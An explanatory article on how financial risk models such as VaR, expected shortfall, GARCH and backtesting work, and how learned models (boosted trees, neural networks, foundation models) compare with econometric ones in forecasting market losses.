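# Learned models in financial risk management: how they measure and reduce risk, and when they fail

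## What does a financial risk model estimate, and how is it checked?

A financial risk model estimates how much a bank, fund or lender could lose on what it holds, and how likely losses of each size are. Firms use the estimates to limit traders' positions, price loans, and decide how much capital to hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Large banks have run such models on their trading books since the 1990s, and for most of that time nearly all were statistical models with a simple, fixed form. Firms now also use learned models for some of this work, such as boosted decision trees, neural networks and language models, whose form comes mostly from training data. Both kinds estimate the same quantities and can be checked with the same tests.

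### Risk factors and the loss distribution

A portfolio gains or loses value when its risk factors move, such as interest rates, share indices and exchange rates. For a portfolio with $60 million in shares and $40 million in government bonds, the main risk factors are a share index and the interest rates at various maturities. The US capital rule for trading books, eCFR's *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), requires a large bank's model to cover interest rates, credit spreads (the extra yield that lenders demand from riskier borrowers), share prices, exchange rates and commodity prices where they matter. For major currencies, the model must also split the range of maturities into at least six segments, because short and long rates do not always move together.

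The model first estimates how the risk factors might move by tomorrow, then reprices the portfolio under each move. That gives a loss distribution, a list of possible losses with a probability for each. Suppose the model generates 1,000 equally likely outcomes for the $100 million portfolio. The ten worst losses run from $2.4 million to $3.3 million in steps of $0.1 million, and the eleventh worst is $2.3 million.

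Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that should be exceeded only a stated share of the time. Here the one-day 99% VaR is $2.3 million, since ten outcomes in 1,000 are worse. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, which is $2.85 million for the worst 1%. If only the worst loss changed, from $3.3 million to $30 million, as it might if the fund had sold insurance against a crash, VaR would stay at $2.3 million but ES would rise to $5.52 million.

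VaR does not measure how large the worst losses are. This is the main reason the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes international capital standards, replaced it with ES at the 97.5% level in its newer formula for market-risk capital. The two measures are almost equal if daily changes in the portfolio follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of $1 million, for example, the 99% VaR is $2.33 million and the 97.5% ES is $2.34 million. The gap widens when large losses are more common than the normal distribution implies, as they usually are in financial markets.

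Both measures also need a holding period. US capital requirements are based on a ten-business-day VaR, and banks may convert a one-day figure if they can justify the method. The usual conversion multiplies by the square root of ten, which turns $2.33 million into about $7.4 million. It assumes each day's move is independent of the last.

### Losses on loans

Loans rarely trade, so lenders calculate the expected loss differently, as the product of three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a period, usually a year. Loss given default (LGD), a measure of severity, is the share of the debt that the lender never recovers. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at default, which for a credit line can be well above today's balance because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it. For a loan book with an EAD of $100 million, a PD of 2%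 and an LGD of 45%, the expected loss is $0.9 million a year.

Multiplying the average PD by the average LGD understates the expected loss when the two rise together. Suppose that in half of all years the PD is 1% and the LGD is 30%, and in the other half the PD is 3% and the LGD is 60%, because collateral sells for less when many borrowers default at once. The averages are still 2% and 45%. On a $100 million exposure, the loss is $0.3 million in a good year and $1.8 million in a bad one. The average loss is therefore $1.05 million, about a sixth more than the $0.9 million given by multiplying the averages. Lenders also need capital to cover the larger losses in bad years.

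### Two conventional models, and what a learned model changes

Historical simulation is the simplest market-risk model. A bank takes the daily changes in every risk factor over, for example, the past 500 days, applies each day's changes to its current portfolio, and sorts the 500 resulting losses. The 99% VaR is the sixth-worst loss. The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of losses, but it cannot produce a market move larger than any in its window. It also needs a long window, because only the few worst days determine the estimate. In his course slides *Backtesting And Stresstesting* (2025), the economist Jon Danielsson puts the minimum for a 99% VaR at 300 days.

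GARCH(1,1) starts instead from the observation that turbulent days come in clusters. It is an econometric model, meaning that its form is fixed in advance and only a few parameters come from data. It forecasts tomorrow's variance, the square of the standard deviation, in one line:

σ²(tomorrow) = ω + α · r²(today) + β · σ²(today)

Here r is today's return (strictly, its deviation from the average), σ² is the variance, and ω, α and β are the three parameters. With returns in per cent, plausible values for a share index are ω = 0.02, α = 0.10 and β = 0.88. The long-run variance is then ω / (1 − α − β) = 1, a daily standard deviation of 1%, so the $100 million portfolio has a 99% VaR of $2.33 million if the shocks are normal. If the portfolio then falls by 5% in a day, tomorrow's variance becomes 0.02 + 2.5 + 0.88 = 3.4, the standard deviation 1.84%, and the VaR about $4.3 million. The effect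 halves in about 34 trading days. Under historical simulation, the same crash hardly changes VaR, because the bad day enters the window as the worst of 500 and VaR moves up by only one place in the ranking.

GARCH adjusts quickly, but only after the first large loss, so its forecast was still $2.33 million on the day of the 5% fall. It also needs at least as much history as historical simulation, since Danielsson recommends 500 days or more for estimating it.

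A learned model replaces the fixed formula with a flexible one. A small neural network with 20 inputs and two layers of 32 units has about 1,800 parameters, compared with three for GARCH. Its inputs can include other markets' moves, option prices, trading volumes or news, and training determines how the network combines them. The network can therefore learn patterns that nobody specified, such as a rise in credit spreads that matters only when trading volume is low, but it can just as easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

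Danielsson thinks structured models may do better when the modeller knows a lot about the underlying process, especially with samples as small as those in risk forecasting. In market risk, ten years of daily data on one portfolio contain 2,500 observations, and only about 25 of them lie beyond the 99% VaR. A card issuer, by contrast, has millions of accounts and a steady supply of defaults and frauds to learn from. The case for or against learned models depends largely on which of these situations a firm is in.

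### When the past stops being a guide

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which a firm uses it. Its two forms require different fixes.

A model's inputs can change after training. Suppose a lender trains a default model on borrowers whose debts are at most three times their income, then starts to receive applications from people whose debts are five times their income. The link between debt and default may not have changed, but the model has no data on such borrowers and has to extrapolate. The lender can solve the problem by collecting data on them or by declining to lend to them.

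The other is a change in how inputs relate to losses. For example, loan applicants may look the same as before, but after a rise in interest rates, people with the same income and debts default twice as often. The relationship between assets can also change. If the shares in the example portfolio have a daily standard deviation of 1.2% and the bonds 0.5%, and bonds tend to rise when shares fall, with a correlation of −0.3, the 99% VaR under a normal distribution is about $1.6 million. If the correlation changes to +0.6, the VaR rises to about $2.0 million, although neither asset has become more volatile. The same fall in share prices now tends to cause a larger loss because bonds tend to fall too. Adding more old data cannot fix this, because those data reflect the earlier relationship.

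A tail event is a loss far out in the distribution, with few or no precedents in the data. It can happen without any change in the distribution, so one will eventually occur even if the model is accurate. A single terrible day looks the same whether it was an unlucky draw from the old distribution or the first draw from a new one, and only later losses can distinguish the two cases. If the portfolio's volatility doubles and the model keeps its old forecast of $2.33 million, losses will exceed that forecast on about 12% of days, or roughly 31 times a year instead of two or three.

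The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) makes a similar distinction. It separates faults in the model from random chance, and lists unexpectedly high volatility and changed correlations as other explanations for a miss. The Committee accepted that such changes can affect any VaR model, because all VaR models infer future risk from past behaviour.

### The backtest

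A backtest compares past risk forecasts with what then happened. Each evening the bank's model produces a one-day 99% VaR for the bank's current positions. The next day the bank records its profit or loss, and if the loss exceeds the VaR, the day counts as an exception. Once a quarter the bank counts the exceptions over the past 250 business days, about a year. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

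The test uses one-day forecasts even where capital is based on a longer horizon, because traders change the portfolio over ten days, which makes the comparison meaningless. Even within one day, trading can add losses that the model was not designed to measure, and fee income can hide a bad model by improving the result. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, therefore requires banks to count exceptions twice, once using actual results and once using the results that end-of-day positions would have produced if left unchanged. The larger count applies.

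The number of exceptions affects required capital through a multiplier. Under the US rule in the eCFR, the VaR part of the requirement is the greater of the previous day's VaR and 3 times the 60-day average VaR. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions and reaches 4 at ten. For a book with an average ten-day VaR of $7.4 million, a year with ten exceptions would raise this part of the requirement from about $22 million to nearly $30 million. The rule applies only to banks with much larger books, whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $1 billion or 10% of total assets. The newer Basel formula uses lower multipliers, from 1.50 to 2.00, and applies them to ES.

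The next table, from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, gives the multiplier and the probability for each count. The wrong model in the table has a true coverage of 98% instead of 99%, so losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if it is wrong twice as often | US multiplier | Newer Basel multiplier |
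|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

If each day is an independent trial with probability p of an exception, the number of exceptions in 250 days follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Summing over k from 0 to 4 gives the chance of a pass, which is 89.2% for a correct model (p = 0.01) and 43.9% for a model with twice the correct exception rate (p = 0.02). A correct model therefore has five or more exceptions, and fails, in about 11% of years. Over five years, it has about a 43% chance of failing at least once.

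Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If seven or more exceptions counted as a failure, a correct model would fail only 1.4% of the time, but a model with exceptions on 3% of days, three times the intended rate, would pass 37.5% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off works, so it uses three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

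The backtest's weakness may matter less in dollars than the percentages suggest. Under a normal distribution, a 98% VaR is $2.05 million and the correct 99% figure is $2.33 million, so the model that passes the backtest 44% of the time understates VaR by about 12%. The increase in the capital multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40 at five exceptions is roughly enough to make up that gap. With fatter tails the shortfall is larger, and the exception count does not show how much larger.

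More data would make the test more reliable. Danielsson recommends a test period long enough to expect at least ten exceptions, which for a 99% model is 1,000 trading days, or about four years. If 15 or more exceptions counted as a failure, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time, and a model with 98% coverage would pass only about 10% of the time. But in four years markets can change and the bank can rebuild its model, so the result may not apply to the current model or market.

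All these figures are calculated on the assumption that exceptions arrive independently, but in a crisis they don't. Ten exceptions in three weeks, like the clusters many banks recorded in March 2020, may all have one cause. The 1996 framework allows a supervisor to treat such a cluster as one regime shift, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Statisticians test for clustering by checking whether an exception is more likely the day after another one.

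These tests don't depend on how a bank produced the forecast, so they work on a neural network as well as on GARCH. The danger with a learned model arises during development. As Danielsson points out, an analyst who runs a backtest on past data already has the outcomes and can adjust the model until it looks good. A model with thousands of parameters and dozens of training settings can be adjusted in far more ways than one with three parameters. The US rule reduces the problem by defining a backtest as a comparison on data that the developers did not use, but a team that tries fifty variants on the same held-out years has in effect used those years for development.

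### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

A 99% VaR forecast is a loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, so counting the days with larger losses is enough to check it. Competing forecasts can be scored fairly with a daily penalty, equal to 0.99 times the amount by which the loss exceeds the forecast or 0.01 times the amount by which it falls short. The true 99% VaR has the lowest average penalty over time. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if it has such a scoring rule.

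As Wang and Yu (2026) summarise in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, no scoring rule singles out the correct ES alone, but some single out the correct pair of VaR and ES. Most ES tests therefore also need a VaR forecast. One recent statistic they describe is each day's loss in excess of VaR, or zero if there is none, divided by the average excess that the two forecasts imply. If both forecasts are correct, the statistic averages one.

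In the earlier example, with a 99% VaR of $2.3 million and an ES of $2.85 million, the ten bad days in 1,000 bring the average to exactly one. Replacing the worst of these losses with the $30 million loss raises the average to about 5.9, but the exception count used in a VaR test stays at ten. The statistic therefore registers the extreme loss, but most of the signal comes from one day, so the forecast would look fine in a year without such a day.

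Because the test relies on the reported VaR, an error in the VaR can make the statistic drift above one even when the ES is correct, giving the bank a false alarm. Counting the days on which losses exceed the ES forecast isn't an adequate alternative, because it misses losses that grow in size without becoming more frequent. Wang and Yu's method drops the reported VaR, tries a range of candidate values, and takes the result that gives the least evidence against the ES forecast. It assumes that the VaR follows a GARCH-type pattern.

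Basel rules base capital on ES, but the bank-wide backtest still counts exceptions to a 99% VaR. Individual trading desks are tested at both 99% and 97.5%. A desk can no longer use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year, whereas a correct model would average 2.5 and about 6. These limits catch badly broken models, but a learned model could pass all of them and still understate losses on the worst days.

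### Where learned models are in use

The newest official figures on AI adoption come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, released on 26 October 2026. It found that 86% of firms had adopted AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Previous editions found 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The newest results are self-reported by about 100 firms, so a change of a few points between editions means little.

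These totals cover AI of any kind, so they may include a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot as well as one that prices loans with boosted trees. The 86% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of firms that use learned models for risk.

Fraud detection is one of the better-established uses. A model scores each payment as it arrives, and customers' complaints soon show which scores were wrong. Firms in the 2024 survey saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, combating fraud and money laundering, and cybersecurity. Credit is a newer use, at least for decisions that matter to the whole financial system. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England described AI adoption as moving into credit risk assessment and trading. Learned models also forecast volatility and VaR for trading books and give early warning of a borrower or market heading for trouble. The survey's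 headline results include no separate figure for either use.

Firms remain reluctant to let these systems act. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report on the survey, 80% of firms have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), but only 2% grant them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and only 24% of firms report a deep understanding of those third-party systems. This makes backtesting harder, because a bank that cannot see how a supplier trained a model cannot easily tell which years of data were left out of the training.

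Learned models probably play a much smaller part in setting bank capital. The US rule does not forbid them, since it allows any generally accepted approach. Its examples are historical simulation, the variance-covariance method (which works from volatilities and correlations) and Monte Carlo simulation (which draws random scenarios). But a bank needs written approval before it uses any model for capital, and people independent of the model's developers must validate it. Neither the rule nor the survey's headline results show how many approved models contain a learned component.

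The room for banks' own models in capital calculations is also shrinking. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule*, proposed in March 2026, would stop banks from using their own models to calculate capital for credit risk and operational risk (losses from failed processes, fraud and the like). For market risk, a standard formula would become the default, and banks could use internal models only after approval, one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). Risk managers expect reforms along these lines to bring models back on only a limited number of desks, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). A learned model that misjudges risk at a large bank is therefore more likely to cause harm through trading limits, hedges and lending decisions than through the official capital figure.

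## How does a learned model estimate what a portfolio could lose?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize an average penalty over past days, and the choice of penalty determines what the model estimates. With squared error, the forecasts approach the average outcome, which for a portfolio's daily loss is close to zero and of little use to a risk manager. A VaR model needs a penalty that is lowest when the forecast is a high percentile of losses, and a model that also estimates ES needs a more complex penalty.

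### Training towards a percentile

The standard training penalty for VaR is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, which is the same rule described earlier for scoring competing VaR forecasts. For a 99% VaR, it multiplies the forecast error by 0.99 when the actual loss is above the forecast and by 0.01 when it is below. With a forecast of $2 million and errors measured in millions of dollars, the penalty is 0.99 for an actual loss of $3 million and 0.01 for an actual loss of $1 million.

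Suppose losses exceed the forecast on a share p of days. Raising the forecast by one dollar lowers the penalty by 99 cents on those days and raises it by one cent on every other day, so the average penalty changes by 0.01 − p dollars. If p is 3%, the average penalty falls by two cents, so training raises the forecast. If p is 0.5%, the average penalty rises by half a cent, so training lowers the forecast. The average penalty stops changing at p = 1%, where the forecast is the 99% VaR by definition. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed that only penalties of this shape, two lines of different slope meeting at the forecast or a stretched version of them, reliably have their lowest average at a quantile.

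Because the forecast depends on the model's inputs, training with the same penalty can adjust it separately for different kinds of days. If losses exceed the forecast on 6% of turbulent days and almost never on quiet ones, the model can lower its average penalty by raising the forecast for turbulent days and lowering it for quiet ones. The model doesn't have to assume that returns follow a normal distribution, or any other.

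When the portfolio's loss exceeds the forecast, raising the forecast by a dollar reduces the quantile loss by 99 cents, whether the portfolio lost $2.1 million or $30 million. This stops one freak day from dominating the training, but the model learns nothing about how large losses beyond the VaR can be.

### Why expected shortfall needs VaR beside it

Gneiting also showed that no penalty of this kind exists for ES alone. A small example shows why. Portfolio A loses $3 million on 2% of days, and portfolio B loses $6 million on 0.5% of days. Neither loses anything on the other days. For both portfolios, the average loss on the worst 1% of days is $3 million, so a penalty for ES would need its lowest average at $3 million for each.

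A third portfolio behaves like A on half its days and like B on the other half, and no one can tell in advance which days are which. Its average penalty is the mean of the penalties for A and B, so it must also be lowest at $3 million. But this portfolio loses $6 million on 0.25% of days and $3 million on 1% of days, so its worst 1% of days average $3.75 million. The penalty would therefore train a model to estimate $3 million when the correct figure is $3.75 million.

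The pair of VaR and ES does have suitable penalties, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved. Most studies use one member of their family, FZ0, which Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, used to fit their models. With L for the actual loss, V for the VaR forecast and E for the ES forecast, all as positive numbers, the version for the worst 1% is:

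FZ0 = [V + max(L − V, 0) / 0.01] / E + ln(E) − 1

The part in square brackets is the quantile loss in another form. Its average, M, is lowest when V is the true VaR, and M then equals the true ES. The whole expression averages M/E + ln(E) − 1, which is lowest when E = M. Training therefore pushes V towards the true VaR and E towards the true ES at the same time.

For the portfolio described earlier, with a VaR of $2.3 million and an ES of $2.85 million, the penalty for a day without an exception is about 0.85. The penalty is about 36 for a day with a $3.3 million loss and about 973 for a day with a $30 million loss, which is more than a thousand ordinary days combined. The size of the loss affects the ES forecast, as it should, but one extreme day can dominate a training run.

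FZ0 works only if E is larger than V and both are positive, and an unconstrained neural network would sometimes break that rule. *ReSGA* (Zhang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) solves this by passing each of the network's two unrestricted scores through the function ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The first result is the VaR, and the sum of the two is the ES. For example, scores of 2.2 and −0.3 give a VaR of 2.31 and an ES of 2.86.

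Learned models differ from econometric ones in the function that connects the inputs to V and E, not in the use of FZ0. Patton and his co-authors fit econometric models with FZ0, including a version of GARCH.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts days into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether volatility over the past 20 days was above 1.5%, and gives the same forecast for every day in a group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the total so far. For squared error, *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) describes starting from the sample average, then repeatedly fitting a tree to the forecast's errors and adding that tree to the forecast.

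With the quantile loss, the "error" is 0.99 for each day on which the portfolio's loss exceeded the current forecast and −0.01 for every other day. Suppose the current forecast is $2 million for all of 1,000 training days, and 15 losses exceed it, 12 of them among the 200 most volatile days. The average error in each group is the share of days on which the loss exceeded the forecast, minus 1%, which gives 0.05 for the volatile days and about −0.006 for the rest. A tree that separates the two groups would raise the forecast for the volatile days and lower it slightly for the others.

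*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* warns that boosting is susceptible to outliers, and its authors therefore expected it to do poorly on volatility data. The warning applies most strongly to squared error, because under the quantile loss every exception has the same error of 0.99, however large the loss.

The shortage of exceptions is the bigger difficulty. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, give their trees the last five daily returns, the standard deviation of the last 20, and the square and sign of the most recent one. They use LightGBM, a common program for boosted trees, to fit a separate set of 100 trees for each percentile, and refit them on 192 past days for every new forecast. Only about two of those days would lie beyond a correct 99% VaR, and each group in a tree must contain at least 20 days, so the forecast rests on very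 few losses. Because the percentiles come from separate models, the 99% VaR can come out smaller than the 97.5% VaR. Trees also cannot predict a loss larger than those in their training data, which matters most in a crash.

### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, a set of numbers called the hidden state carries information from one day to the next. Qiu, Lazar and Nakata (2024), in *VaR and ES forecasting via recurrent neural network-based stateful models*, built nearly the smallest version possible, with one hidden number, h, and one input, yesterday's squared return:

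h(today) = b + u · r²(yesterday) + w · h(yesterday)

This has the same form as the variance equation of GARCH(1,1), as the authors note. GARCH needs an assumed or separately estimated distribution of shocks to get from variance to VaR. This network instead has an output layer that converts h directly into VaR and ES, and training with FZ0 sets all the parameters together. A second version takes the square root of h first, which makes it more like GARCH, because VaR grows in proportion to the standard deviation, not the variance. A third version combines the first two. These networks have so few parameters and such a fixed form that they are learned models only in a limited sense.

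Training software usually cuts a long history into batches and resets the hidden state to zero at the start of each one. The reset erases any information the state held about a turbulent period in the previous batch. Qiu and her co-authors turn the reset off, which is what "stateful" means in their title.

The networks were tested on 60 return series simulated from a GARCH process, for which the true VaR and ES are known. At the 1% level, the correlation between forecast and true VaR averaged between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the version of the network and how fat the tails were. This is an easy test for a network that resembles GARCH. A high correlation also shows only that the forecasts rise and fall at the right times, so they could still be consistently too high or too low.

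### One network for thousands of firms

GARCH and the small recurrent networks are fitted to one asset at a time, so each has only that asset's few bad days to learn from. Zhang and colleagues train a single network on monthly returns for more than 40,000 US stocks from 1926 onwards. Each observation also includes 153 characteristics of the firm, such as its past returns, valuation and debt, which they convert to ranks within each month to limit the effect of outliers.

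The network, ReSGA, has three parts. An encoder condenses the recent history of each stock's characteristics and groups similar stocks together. A retriever looks up relevant older episodes from the stock's own past and from other stocks in its group. A decoder combines these results into the two scores that become VaR and ES. The paper's preferred version has about a million parameters and is trained on about two million observations.

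At the authors' 5% level, two million observations include about 100,000 losses beyond the VaR, compared with 25 for a 99% VaR on ten years of daily data. The real gain is smaller, because a single crash causes tail losses in thousands of stocks in the same month.

ReSGA also forecasts the risk of each stock, not of a portfolio. Adding up the individual ES figures gives the portfolio's ES only if every stock has its worst months at the same time. Otherwise the sum is too high, so a risk manager still needs to estimate how the stocks move together.

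### Foundation models used without retraining

A time-series foundation model is a network trained in advance on a very large collection of series from many fields. It forecasts a new series from that series' own history, without re-estimating its parameters. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026), most of the models receive the last 1,000 daily volatility figures for an asset and return a forecast. The window then moves forward by one day, and the model's parameters stay the same. A conventional model in the same study is re-estimated on 1,000 days of data at every step.

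*Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen, 2024) tests Google's TimesFM, which was pretrained mostly on non-financial data such as search trends, Wikipedia page views, electricity use, traffic and weather. The hope is that general patterns, such as persistence and a slow return to the average, carry over to markets.

VaR poses a more basic problem because TimesFM came with forecasts for only nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, so it could not estimate VaR beyond the 90% level. Goel and colleagues had to retrain part of the model on stock returns to get the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels, after which it was no longer zero-shot. Several of the newer models in Brini's study also produce only those nine percentiles. Without retraining, such models can forecast volatility, but a risk manager needs another method to estimate the tail.

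### Forecasting volatility first

The two-step route, called filtered historical simulation, first forecasts tomorrow's volatility with any model, conventional or learned, then takes the tail from past returns. In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, Kilic (2026) measures each day's realized volatility from five-minute returns. A conventional model called HAR predicts future volatility as a weighted sum of the latest day's volatility and its averages over the past week and month. Kilic gives the same three numbers to boosted trees and neural networks, which can combine them nonlinearly.

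One common penalty for this step, QLIKE, is ln(F) + A/F, where F is the forecast and A the actual volatility. It penalizes a forecast of half the actual volatility more than a forecast of double. If volatility turns out to be 2%, the penalty is 0.31 higher for a forecast of 1% than for a perfect one, but only 0.19 higher for a forecast of 4%. FZ0 has the same form, with the tail in place of volatility.

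In the second step, the bank divides each past return by the volatility forecast for that day, then multiplies the result by tomorrow's forecast. Suppose the $100 million portfolio once fell by 1.5% when forecast volatility was 0.6%, a move of 2.5 standard deviations. If tomorrow's forecast is 2%, the rescaled loss is 5%, or $5 million. A 4% fall on a day with forecast volatility of 3% becomes a loss of only $2.7 million. The bank then ranks the rescaled losses and calculates VaR and ES as in ordinary historical simulation. If the sixth-worst of 500 rescaled returns is a loss of 2.6 standard deviations, tomorrow's VaR is $5.2 million. With a volatility forecast of 0.8%, it would be $2.1 million.

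This method gives the learned model an easier task, because every day provides a volatility figure and the model can learn from the whole record, not only the few worst days. The estimated loss can also exceed any in the record, because a large shock from a calm period may be multiplied by a high volatility forecast. However, the method assumes that the distribution of shocks stays the same once volatility is divided out. VaR and ES therefore always rise and fall in the same proportion, whereas a model trained with FZ0 can let ES rise faster than VaR when crashes become more severe. Errors in the volatility forecast also carry over in full, so a forecast that is 20% too low makes both figures 20% too low.

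Studies disagree on which of these approaches forecasts best. All of the approaches give the risk manager a number with no explanation of where it comes from.

### Which holdings drive the loss

Component VaR divides a portfolio's VaR among its holdings. Each holding's component is its size times the sensitivity of VaR to that size. Doubling every position doubles the VaR, so the components add up exactly to the total, as they do for any measure with that property. If returns are normal, a holding's share of the VaR is its covariance with the portfolio divided by the portfolio's variance.

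An example portfolio holds $60 million of shares with a daily volatility of 1.2% and $40 million of bonds with a daily volatility of 0.4%. Their daily standard deviations are $0.72 million and $0.16 million. With a correlation of −0.2, the portfolio's variance is 0.72² + 0.16² − 2 · 0.2 · 0.72 · 0.16 = 0.498, so its standard deviation is $0.706 million and its 99% VaR is $1.64 million. The bonds contribute 0.16² − 0.2 · 0.72 · 0.16 = 0.0026 to the variance, about 0.5% of the total. If the correlation moves to +0.5, the VaR rises to $1.89 million and the bonds' share of the variance rises to 12.6%.

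The component figures also give the effect of a small trade. Another $1 million of bonds would add only about $200 to the VaR at the old correlation, but about $6,000 at the new one.

The covariance formula does not work for a model that produces scenarios or rescaled past returns without assuming a normal distribution. A bank can instead average each holding's loss over the worst 1% of scenarios, and these averages add up to the portfolio's ES. The same calculation for VaR is much less stable because it depends on the single scenario at the threshold. Neither calculation is possible for a model trained only on the portfolio's total daily profit and loss, because its output does not separate the holdings.

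### Shapley values

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, can also divide a portfolio's VaR among its holdings. Each holding's Shapley value is the average change in VaR from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the holdings. Shares alone have a VaR of $1.67 million and bonds alone $0.37 million. At a correlation of −0.2, adding bonds after shares lowers the VaR by $0.03 million, while adding them first raises it by $0.37 million. The bonds' Shapley value is the average of these two changes, $0.17 million.

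| | Correlation −0.2 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $1.64 million | $1.89 million |
| Bonds' component VaR | $0.01 million (0.5%) | $0.24 million (12.6%) |
| Bonds' Shapley value | $0.17 million (10.3%) | $0.29 million (15.5%) |

Both methods divide the same total, but they assign very different portions to the bonds. The Shapley value gives half its weight to a portfolio with no shares in it, which the fund does not own. Component VaR is the better guide for a decision about a small trade, while Shapley values are better for estimating what would happen if the fund dropped a whole holding or business line. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 holdings have more than a million possible combinations.

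With learned models, Shapley values more often explain the forecast itself. They divide the gap between today's forecast and the model's average forecast among inputs such as recent returns, credit spreads and option prices. A large value for credit spreads means that spreads raised the forecast, but the portfolio might not lose money if spreads widened. A firm that hedged against wider spreads because of that value might be hedging the wrong risk.

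Correlated inputs make these figures harder to trust. The calculation needs the model's output with some inputs missing, but most models cannot run without all of them, so the usual method fills the gaps with values from other days. That can pair the share-price volatility of March 2020 with option prices from a quiet summer. No such day has ever occurred, so the model's output for it is largely guesswork, yet that output is included in the average. Filling the gaps only with values that fit the known inputs avoids this, but if an input the model does not use is correlated with one it does, this method can assign importance to the unused input.

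Similar inputs also split their shared contribution to a forecast. Suppose market stress adds $0.6 million to a VaR forecast, and credit spreads and option prices, which rise together, are each assigned $0.3 million. Interest rates, which add $0.4 million, then rank first, although stress matters more. After retraining, the model might rely on option prices alone, which would raise their contribution to $0.6 million with hardly any change in the forecast.

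Zhang and colleagues call this the dilution problem. To address it, they sort the 153 characteristics into 13 themes, set a whole theme to zero, and record how much the FZ0 loss increases. Five themes (value, low risk, momentum, quality and short-term reversal) account for more than 90% of the total increase. Low risk, which includes measures of past volatility, mattered most between April and September 2020. Grouping deals with dilution within a theme, but importance can still be split between related themes, and quality and low leverage rose and fell together in some months. Setting a theme to zero also creates combinations of characteristics that no real firm could have. The percentages measure how much each theme contributes to the model's accuracy, not how much of a predicted loss comes from it.

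## Do learned models forecast market losses better than older statistical ones?

Whether learned models forecast market losses better depends mostly on how much data they have. Learned models given only the past volatility of one share or index have roughly matched a simple econometric formula and done worse than the best econometric models. Learned models given 153 characteristics for each of thousands of companies have clearly beaten the standard econometric models, although a plain linear model with the same data does almost as well.

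Most of these studies compare volatility forecasts. Only some also test the VaR and ES that a risk manager would calculate from those forecasts.

### Forecasts from one asset's own history

The usual benchmark is HAR, a conventional formula based on daily, weekly and monthly volatility. Kilic compared it with four other econometric models and five learned ones: boosted trees (XGBoost), a feedforward neural network and three recurrent networks. Kilic re-estimated the models once a year and used them to forecast S&P 500 volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead, from 2006 to 2025.

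Two econometric models performed best. Markov-switching HAR assumes that the market is in one of two hidden states, each with its own coefficients, and weights the two forecasts by the estimated probability of each state. ARFIMA lets a shock to volatility fade over many months. The table gives the forecasts' average squared error and the share of days on which the loss exceeded a one-day 99% VaR based on those forecasts.

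| Model | Squared error, 1 day ahead | Squared error, 22 days ahead | Days beyond the 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.246 | 1.28% |
| Markov-switching HAR | 0.051 | 0.155 | 0.99% |
| ARFIMA | 0.104 | 0.104 | 1.16% |
| Boosted trees | 0.102 | 0.276 | 1.16% |
| Feedforward network | 0.093 | 0.261 | 1.20% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.103 | 0.270 | 1.23% |

The learned models did no better than HAR on squared error, and Markov-switching HAR had the lowest one-day error in 19 of the 20 years. Kilic then repeated the exercise on 40 US shares from 2015 to 2025. The best learned model beat plain HAR on some shares. At 22 days, for example, it had a lower average absolute error on 65% of them. But it never had a lower average error than a share's best econometric model, at any horizon or on any of three error measures.

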